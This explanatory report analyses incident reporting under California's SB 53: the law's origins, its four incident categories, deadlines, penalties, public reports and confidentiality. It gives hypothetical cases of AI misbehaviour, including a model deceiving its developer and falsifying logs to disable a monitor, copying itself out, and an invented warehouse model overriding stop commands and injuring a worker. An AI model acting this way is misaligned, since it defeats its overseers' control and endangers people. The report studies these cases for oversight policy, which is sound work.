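# Critical safety incident reporting under California's SB 53

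## What is SB 53, and where did its incident-reporting rule come from?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires companies to disclose information, and it sets no technical standard that a model has to meet. The largest developers must publish and follow a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Every developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model covered by the law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which fall into four categories listed in the law, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Members of the public may report them too.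 The law bars retaliation against certain employees who disclose dangers, and a large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### The basic terms

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis dated 11 September, sets out the definitions as they stood after the last amendments. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind general-purpose chatbots. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual calculations). That is ten times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk by default.

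A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier disclosure duties, but all frontier developers must report incidents.

*Catastrophic risk* has the longest definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

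- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already publicly available in similar form, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. These limits affect incident reporting because two of the four categories of critical safety incident refer to catastrophic risk.

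### The incident clause in SB 1047

The reporting rule descends from SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by Wiener that passed both houses in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was titled, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crime-like conduct by a model under limited human oversight. It also covered other harms of comparable severity. The bill would have applied to models trained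 with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some fine-tuned versions of them.

SB 1047 called the reportable event an "artificial intelligence safety incident" and defined it as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways: the model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request; someone stole, misused or leaked its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), or the weights "escaped"; technical or administrative controls failed critically; or someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

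Nobody had to be hurt for the first three of these to apply. A theft of weights could be reportable on the day it happened if it raised the risk of critical harm. The bill did not define "demonstrably", so a developer would have had to judge for itself how much evidence of added risk turned a malfunction into an incident.

The developer had 72 hours to report after learning of the incident or learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The second trigger would have made it hard to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. SB 53 has no equivalent trigger, and its 15-day deadline runs from the developer "discovering" the incident.

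Early drafts of SB 1047 sent incident reports to a proposed new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but the final text sent them to the Attorney General. The version history in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten rounds of amendment between March and August 2024. The final text required only developers to report incidents. Neither the incident clause nor the bill's official digest mentions any channel for the public, though employees and contractors could have taken concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The digest also lists the documents that SB 1047 would have shielded from the California Public Records Act, the state law that lets anyone request government records. The list includes safety protocols and audit reports but not incident reports.

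Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He thought any framework had to rest on empirical evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the long passages of his message that the committee's analyses reproduce, he does not object to incident reporting.

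### What the California Report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill but included a full chapter on "adverse event reporting", a term borrowed from medicine.

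Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments see little of what goes wrong with AI models after release, though developers see much of it. A reporting system would pool what developers and users know, so that officials could spot patterns across companies, warn people and decide whether new rules are needed. It could also reveal harms that no regulator thought to list in advance. The researchers expected the burden to be modest, because companies would report only when something happens and the agency would mostly wait for reports.

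They drew on several existing systems:

- In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the National Transportation Safety Board takes reports of aircraft incidents.
- For road vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects reports of safety defects.
- In public health, two federal agencies jointly run a database of adverse events after vaccination.
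- In cybersecurity, the federal agency CISA accepts both compulsory and voluntary reports through one web portal.

Some of these precedents are less encouraging. Some evidence from vaccine reporting suggests that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports is also estimated to cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, which seems at odds with the claim that the cost is modest. Bommasani and colleagues answered that the benefits of CISA's system probably far exceed that sum. California's burden should also be much smaller, since few companies train models at this scale.

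They favoured mandatory reporting for AI model developers and voluntary reporting for downstream users. They suggested that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. SB 53 did not adopt this exemption.

They recommended criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen risks, but advised starting with a "tightly defined set of harms", because over-inclusive systems in other fields had drowned useful reports in noise. To reconcile these aims, the agency would study the reports it received, look for gaps and revise the criteria, and lawmakers could consider giving it the authority to widen them. They also recommended that reports reach agencies with relevant expertise, which might be able to act under their existing powers.

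### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. The incident-reporting rule was added in the Assembly. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the working group reported, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments based on the group's recommendations. The amendments included a duty to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

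A week later, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the new text in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a 16 July analysis with the same title as the September one. They traced the combination of mandatory developer reports and optional public reports directly to the working group. New York's legislature had just passed a comparable bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline, and staff asked whether SB 53's 15 days was too slow and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to add a requirement that developers alert police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

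He accepted other changes at the same time. One made it a reportable incident when a model first crossed a danger threshold set by its developer. Another exempted incident reports from the Public Records Act. To offset that secrecy, the Attorney General would publish an anonymised annual summary and could pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature and other agencies.

The bill changed again on the Assembly floor, in amendments dated 5 September. The table compares the successive texts.

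| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as the committee amended it, 16 July | SB 53, 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of covered models | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | All frontier developers |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours to an emergency authority if danger is imminent | Same as 16 July |
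| Public channel | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control that damages only property | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it amounts to a catastrophe |
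| First crossing of a danger threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Reportable | Not listed |

The September text therefore covered more companies but fewer events. It dropped the revenue test, so smaller frontier developers also had to report. But the theft of a model's weights, which had been reportable on its own in July, now counted only if somebody was hurt. A model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring now counted only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this narrowing among the changes made to address the opposition's concerns, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Their account is consistent with *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), which reported that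 the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

The same list includes the removal of the Attorney General's rulemaking power. That power would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer", and so decide which companies the law covered, but not change what counted as an incident. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups had objected in July, arguing that the Attorney General should not have unchecked authority over who was subject to the law and that the Legislature should make such decisions. The September text instead has the Department of Technology recommend updated definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" to the Legislature each year. These recommendations do not cover the list of reportable incidents, so the bill does not include the working group's idea of an agency that widens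 the criteria as it learns.

Neither the September analysis nor the hearing transcript explains why the reports were moved to Cal OES. Speed is a poor explanation, because staff had written in July that police could respond to an emergency in ways the Attorney General might not, and in September they repeated the sentence with Cal OES in place of the Attorney General. Confidentiality may have played a part. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning a company's in-house use of its own models, while the September text had large developers send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. Politics may also have mattered. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the transcript of the 11 September hearing, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode described the last amendments as the product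 of negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. Cal OES is part of that administration, whereas voters elect the Attorney General separately.

Encode sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In a July letter, the Secure AI Project and its allies praised the incident rule for following the working group closely, with a narrow list of events that developers must report and an optional reporting channel for everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also wrote in support. It would have preferred federal legislation, but argued that the bill would formalise what leading companies already did and keep competition from pushing them to disclose less about safety.

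The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. In July they objected that a developer could not be expected to report incidents in systems that other companies had built on its model and that it did not control. In both July and September they argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and in September they also asked for 60 days to correct violations without penalty. The objection about missing facts is weaker, because a report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the September text lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more. The objection about modified models is more serious, and the trade groups were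 still asking for a clarification in September.

No speaker at the hearing discussed the incident clause. Wiener presented the bill as a light-touch transparency measure. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked how legislators could know that it would not stifle innovation, and whether people with bad intentions would obey it. Wiener replied that if a disaster happened with no rules in place, the reaction against the industry would be much harsher, and that the bill covered the large laboratories that build the most powerful models. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

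## What must developers report, to whom and how fast?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its incident rule in sections 22757.11 to 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Every frontier developer must report to Cal OES any critical safety incident involving one of its own frontier models. The law encourages but does not require reports about less powerful foundation models.

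### The four categories of critical safety incident

An event is reportable only if it fits one of four categories. All of them require actual harm except deception of the developer.

The first category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, unauthorised changes to them, and their exfiltration (copying or moving them out of the developer's systems). These count only if they result in death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. If thieves copy a model's weights in January and use the copy in an attack that injures someone in June, the developer has nothing to report until June, and it may never learn that the attackers used its model.

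SB 53's whistleblower provisions define this category more broadly. Under that definition, a weights incident also counts if it damages property, and the model can be any foundation model. The broader definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not expand what developers must report.

The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The harm must meet the conditions in the definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is the only category in which property damage can be enough without any injury. Property includes intangible property, so the loss of data could count towards the $1 billion.

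It is less clear whether a catastrophic risk has materialised when the harm falls short of those numbers, for example if a model helped someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but injured 20 people. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, assume that the harm must meet the full threshold, which is the more natural reading. Read literally, the word "foreseeable" in the definition would also exclude a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. However, SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, which might help a state lawyer argue for a broader reading in either case.

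The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The phrase could mean a model that copies itself to outside servers, or just an AI agent that ignores an order to stop. It is also unclear whose control must be lost, although the definition of catastrophic risk mentions both the developer and the user. As with stolen weights, one minor injury is enough. If an out-of-control model wiped a company's records but hurt nobody, the event would be reportable only if it fit another category.

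The deception category has five conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

- the model uses deceptive techniques;
- it uses them against its frontier developer, and not only against a user or another company;
- the deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour;
- the manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

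A model that falsified its activity logs during routine work to hide that it had switched off a monitor could meet these conditions before anyone was hurt. The exception for evaluations depends on the test's purpose. Researchers have nothing to report if a model lies to its overseers in a scenario they built to elicit deception. The exception does not obviously apply if the model tells the same lie during a test of programming skill, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

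The condition about catastrophic risk is probably the hardest to meet. SB 53 gives no baseline for "increased" or measure of "materially", and the event itself has to demonstrate the increase. Arnold and Llerena reached a similar view when they applied the definition to the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without the information a report is supposed to produce.

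That objection is strong for deception and weaker for the other categories, since an injury is usually easier to establish than a model's reasons for acting. There is also a case for some kind of risk condition. Without one, developers might have to report every trivial lie that their monitoring caught, and Bommasani and colleagues had warned that over-inclusive systems make useful reports harder to find. A condition that required only reasonable grounds to suspect a greater risk would have avoided much of that problem while missing fewer incidents.

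### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

The better reading of the 24-hour and 15-day rules is that both apply to the most urgent incidents. The reports go to different recipients, a developer can easily make both, and otherwise Cal OES might never receive reports of these incidents. However, the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer might argue that telling the police replaces the report to Cal OES. A California Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was pending, described the 24-hour rule as an exception in roughly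 this way.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a developer learns that the people who stole its weights plan to use them in an attack tomorrow, SB 53 does not require it to warn anyone, because the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. In practice, the rule mostly covers dangerous cases of deception and dangers that continue after a first injury.

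An invented example shows how the two deadlines work. On 1 March 2027, a frontier model running robots in its developer's warehouse ignores a stop command, and a robot breaks a worker's arm. Managers hear about the injury that day and blame a mechanical fault. On 4 March, an engineer finds log entries suggesting that the model overrode the command. At 9 a.m. on 10 March, investigators confirm this and find that the model is also overriding stop commands at a second warehouse, where a robot could crush someone at any moment. On 20 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition of a loss of control.

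The developer has until 9 a.m. on 11 March to alert an appropriate authority, assuming that it discovered the continuing danger when the investigation ended. The deadline for the Cal OES report depends on what "discovering" means:

| What counts as discovering the incident | Date | Report due at Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Managers learn of the injury | 1 March | 16 March |
| An engineer finds evidence that the model caused it | 4 March | 19 March |
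| The investigation confirms the cause | 10 March | 25 March |
| Lawyers decide that the event qualifies | 20 March | 4 April |

10 March seems the most defensible date, because by then the developer knows every fact that makes the event reportable. 20 March is the least defensible, because a company could postpone its deadline by taking longer to get legal advice. The committee analysis counted the 15 days from the incident itself, which would give 16 March, but the enacted text does not support that.

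SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge of an incident counts as discovery. It could be that of any employee, a senior manager or a contractor who monitors the model. The law also does not address a developer that should have noticed an incident but failed to look. Large frontier developers, however, must publish and follow a framework covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A framework with a clear procedure for escalating suspicions would make a late "discovery" harder to defend.

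### What goes in a report

Cal OES must provide a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer that learns more after filing may submit an amended report but does not have to, so a sparse or mistaken first report could remain the only one. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand documents, question staff or inspect systems.

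The short form makes it easier to meet the deadline, but it limits what officials can learn. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer need not say how it detected the incident, how long that took, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, how quickly it warned the people affected, or whether any harm is continuing. A conscientious developer could cover all of this in its description, but a few sentences would be enough to supply all four items. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to set more detailed requirements and to investigate serious events.

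### Summaries of internal-use risk assessments

Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unlike incident reports, these summaries describe dangers the company foresees, and they are due even if nothing has gone wrong.

The default schedule is every three months. A developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing, and SB 53 does not require the agency to approve the change. Developers submit both kinds of document through the same online portal, according to the agency's guidance page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

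The summaries could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. If a model deceived its developer during internal use without meeting the reporting threshold, the company might still discuss the episode in its next assessment. But the law sets no minimum content for an assessment or its summary. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to disclose an assessment only when it has done one, and no rule sets how thorough it must be, the company has a reason to do less assessment. The requirement to follow a published framework, which must cover risks from internal use, limits this problem but does not remove it, because the company writes the framework.

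### Penalties, and who escapes them

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to send a required summary, makes a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and Cal OES, which receives the reports, cannot impose fines.

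A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. The total could be higher if a court found several violations, but SB 53 does not specify whether each day of delay counts as a new violation. Detection may be a bigger problem than the size of the fine. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This matters particularly for incident reports, because outsiders may not know that an incident occurred.

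Smaller frontier developers must report but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't, because the reporting section applies to "a frontier developer" and the penalty section only to "a large frontier developer". A well-funded new laboratory could train a model above the computing threshold, earn less than $500 million a year and fail to report a death without risking a fine under this law. Smaller developers' compliance depends largely on goodwill, although their safety staff could still take the matter to the Attorney General with protection from retaliation, and SB 53 leaves other laws in force.

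### Complying through a federal standard

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's reporting rule. The agency must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It can qualify even if it does not require reports to California.

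A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state rule to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates SB 53. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become binding in California on a developer that opts into it. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation, which the agency must do if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

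This would spare companies from filing similar reports twice, but California could stop receiving reports directly and would then have to rely on federal officials to pass them on. Cal OES's guidance page does not mention any designated standard.

### The deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted the same four categories of incident but set shorter deadlines. Both states' reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

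New York's governor and legislature disagreed over the reporting deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and wanted developers to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders secured 72 hours and an earlier trigger, but agreed to rewrite most of the RAISE Act to follow California's law. The current rule, in the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains the definitions and penalties.

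In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Capitol News Illinois described as modelled on the California and New York legislation. The Act uses only the reasonable-belief trigger.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
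| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
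| If the developer uses a federal standard | No copy to the state required | Copies of federal reports go to the state at the same time | The standard must also require independent audits |

The reasonable-belief trigger, which SB 1047 also had, may matter as much as the number of hours. In the warehouse example, the log entries found on 4 March might be enough to support a reasonable belief, and reports would then be due in New York and Illinois on 7 March. If not, the confirmed findings of 10 March certainly would be enough, and the reports would be due on 13 March. The most defensible California deadline is 25 March. Because New York has two triggers, a developer might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. But the reasonable-belief trigger would then have almost no effect, so a court would probably apply whichever trigger came first.

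A shorter deadline is not clearly better for every incident. Arnold and Llerena think that a small number of severe events need a rapid response, while many others could wait until the developer has contained the problem. If an early report would interfere with containment, they suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account later. All three states require so little in a report that 72 hours should be enough in most cases, and developers can amend their reports if new facts emerge.

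From January 2027, large developers will probably meet New York's shorter deadlines when reporting to California too. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, which should include most widely used commercial models. A company that has already reported an incident to New York within 72 hours would gain little by waiting another 12 days to report it to Cal OES. New York's law would not require it to report any additional kinds of event, because both laws use the same definition.

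## What can members of the public report, and who may read the reports?

People outside the AI companies can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. SB 53 does not define "member of the public", and it does not require the person reporting to live in California, use the model or have suffered harm. A customer, a security researcher, a hospital or a rival company could file a report. Unlike developers, they have no duty to report and no deadline.

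### The Cal OES portal

Cal OES takes the reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Governor of California (2026) calls the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. On the web page that leads to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES invites developers and the public to "confidentially submit" incident reports. The page links to the text of SB 53 but does not list the four categories of incident, so people have to read the law to find out whether an event counts.

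Members of the public must supply the same four items as developers, two of which can be hard for outsiders to provide. Someone injured by a model will often not know whether the incident involved internal use. The person reporting must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which means making a legal argument about terms that SB 53 does not define.

The four items do not include the name of the developer, the model or the person reporting. They are a minimum, so Cal OES can ask for more. An anonymous report would protect the person who filed it, but officials could not ask them follow-up questions.

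### Which harms fall outside the definition

The public channel uses the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as the developers' reporting duty, so most of the harms people experience when using chatbots fall outside it. These invented examples, all involving a frontier model, illustrate this.

| Event | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug and a patient ends up in hospital | No | Someone is hurt, but nobody stole or altered the weights and nobody lost control of the model |
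| A fraudster uses a model to imitate a relative's voice and steals $50,000 | No | A person directed the model, and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| An AI agent ignores an order to stop and deletes a company's customer records | No | The company lost control, but nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| An AI agent running factory equipment ignores an order to stop and injures a worker | Yes | Loss of control caused bodily injury |

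Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model is a frontier model, because that depends on how much computing power the developer used to train it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. That left out Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with OpenAI's.

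The public reporting channel is probably most useful for injuries at companies that use frontier models, particularly if the developer does not know about the injury or disputes its cause. People outside the developer will rarely see a model deceiving it, and the state would learn of a disaster with more than 50 casualties even without a public report.

Any change to the definition of a critical safety incident would also change what the public can report. In September 2026, Newsom ordered a group of experts to consider changes to state law, including adding loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

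### Whether Cal OES has to read a report

Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but makes review of the public's reports optional. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), noted before the final vote that the agency "may choose whether or not" to review public reports. SB 53 gives no criteria for choosing.

Cal OES does not have to reply to a public report or tell the person who filed it what happened next. SB 53 also does not protect members of the public from retaliation. If a developer cut off a researcher's access to its model because of a report, the researcher would have to seek a remedy under another law.

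### Who else may see a report

SB 53 exempts any critical safety incident report submitted to Cal OES under section 22757.13 from the California Public Records Act. That section also lets members of the public submit reports, so their reports are exempt too. CalMatters described the exemption more narrowly, as covering reports from companies and their employees.

The exemption from disclosure may not cover reports of events that turn out not to be critical safety incidents. A journalist could argue that such a document is not "a report of a critical safety incident" and that Cal OES must release it. Cal OES could reply that the exemption would be of little use if it depended on what the agency later decided about the event. This matters more for the public's reports than for developers', because the public's are more likely to fall outside the definition.

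The exemption applies only to the state's records, so members of the public can still publish what they told Cal OES unless a contract or another law prevents them.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They may then share or withhold the report, whatever the risks. Cal OES does not have to tell the Attorney General when a public report suggests that a developer has concealed an incident, although only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

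Access is tighter for "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which Cal OES must limit to staff with a specific need to know. The rule appears alongside the provision on summaries of internal-use risk assessments, but its wording could also cover reports of incidents during internal use.

### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The first report may come later than that date, because Cal OES's duty only begins then, whereas SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to make its recommendations "on or before" that day. The annual report is not on the list of documents exempt from the Public Records Act, so the public should be able to obtain it.

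The law requires the report to cover only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. This is narrower than the descriptions given by CalMatters, which said the report covers the incidents that the agency receives, and by the committee's staff, who described a summary of all incident reports.

Suppose developers file two reports in a year and the public files 300. Cal OES reviews both developer reports and 40 of the public's, and finds that both developer reports and three of the public's describe separate critical safety incidents. The annual report must then cover five incidents, but Cal OES does not have to say that it left 260 reports unread. A low total could mean that there were few incidents or that Cal OES reviewed few reports.

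Anonymity may also make the report less informative. There are so few frontier developers that a specific description could identify the company, especially if the press has covered the event. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It might avoid these problems by publishing little more than totals.

### The arguments over secrecy

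The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it kept the reports secret because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, an account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring could help someone repeat the method before the developer fixed the weakness.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association were also worried about theft. Their letter, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, warned that cybercriminals and foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that large developers send to Cal OES. A collection of incident reports would be a similar target. This is a reason to improve security at Cal OES, but the public-records exemption does little to prevent theft because it only covers disclosure through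 records requests.

Secrecy may also make developers more candid. A company that expects its report to become public has a reason to write as little as possible. Developers have to report either way, but the law requires so little detail that they can choose how much more to disclose. The committee's staff expected anonymised summaries and discretionary sharing to encourage cooperation between government and industry.

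The argument against keeping incident reports secret is that nobody outside government can check what happened. CalMatters noted that the public cannot get the reports through records requests and will not learn from the annual report which models were involved. Customers therefore cannot avoid a model with a bad record, and researchers cannot compare companies or judge how well Cal OES responded. Voluntary disclosure does not make up for this, as only three of 13 companies that Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford recently studied regularly report incidents, according to CalMatters.

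Officials and legislators may see the reports only if Cal OES chooses to share them, and supporters of the rule can argue that they would do so on the public's behalf. But LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

SB 53 uses a less sweeping method for the documents developers publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The Legislature could apply the same method to incident reports once the developer has fixed the problem. The trade groups would probably resist, since their letter argued that companies should not have to disclose such information even with redactions.

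Security is a strong reason to keep a report confidential while the vulnerability it describes remains unfixed, but it is a poor reason to keep hiding, a year later, which company's model injured someone. Trade secrets are also a weak reason to withhold reports from members of the public, who rarely know any. The privacy of the people who filed the reports is a better reason, but Cal OES could protect it by removing their names.

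### Whether public reports are worth the work

Bommasani and colleagues thought that adding voluntary reports from users to developers' mandatory ones would produce the most evidence. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. For example, the broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

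If Cal OES read the public's reports carefully, it could also find incidents that a developer failed to report. That would partly address the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance.

Running the public reporting channel takes staff time. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that Cal OES's work under SB 53 might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending mainly on staffing, and that setting up the reporting system might add significant one-off costs. The public channel accounts for only part of these costs, since the estimate covers all of the agency's duties under the law. But a well-known portal could attract complaints about every kind of chatbot, and staff would have to find the useful reports among them.

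SB 53 deals with this by making review optional. That protects the agency's budget, but Cal OES could miss a report of a real injury because nobody opened it. A reasonable compromise would be for staff to check every report briefly for a death, an injury or signs that a frontier model was involved, and review only those reports in full. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

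### How the whistleblower route differs

SB 53 gives "covered employees" of frontier developers a separate way to raise concerns. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| | Public channel | Covered employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A critical safety incident | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
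| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | No |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
| Updates | None required | Monthly, if the employee uses a large developer's internal channel |
| Protection from retaliation | None under SB 53 | Yes, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report |

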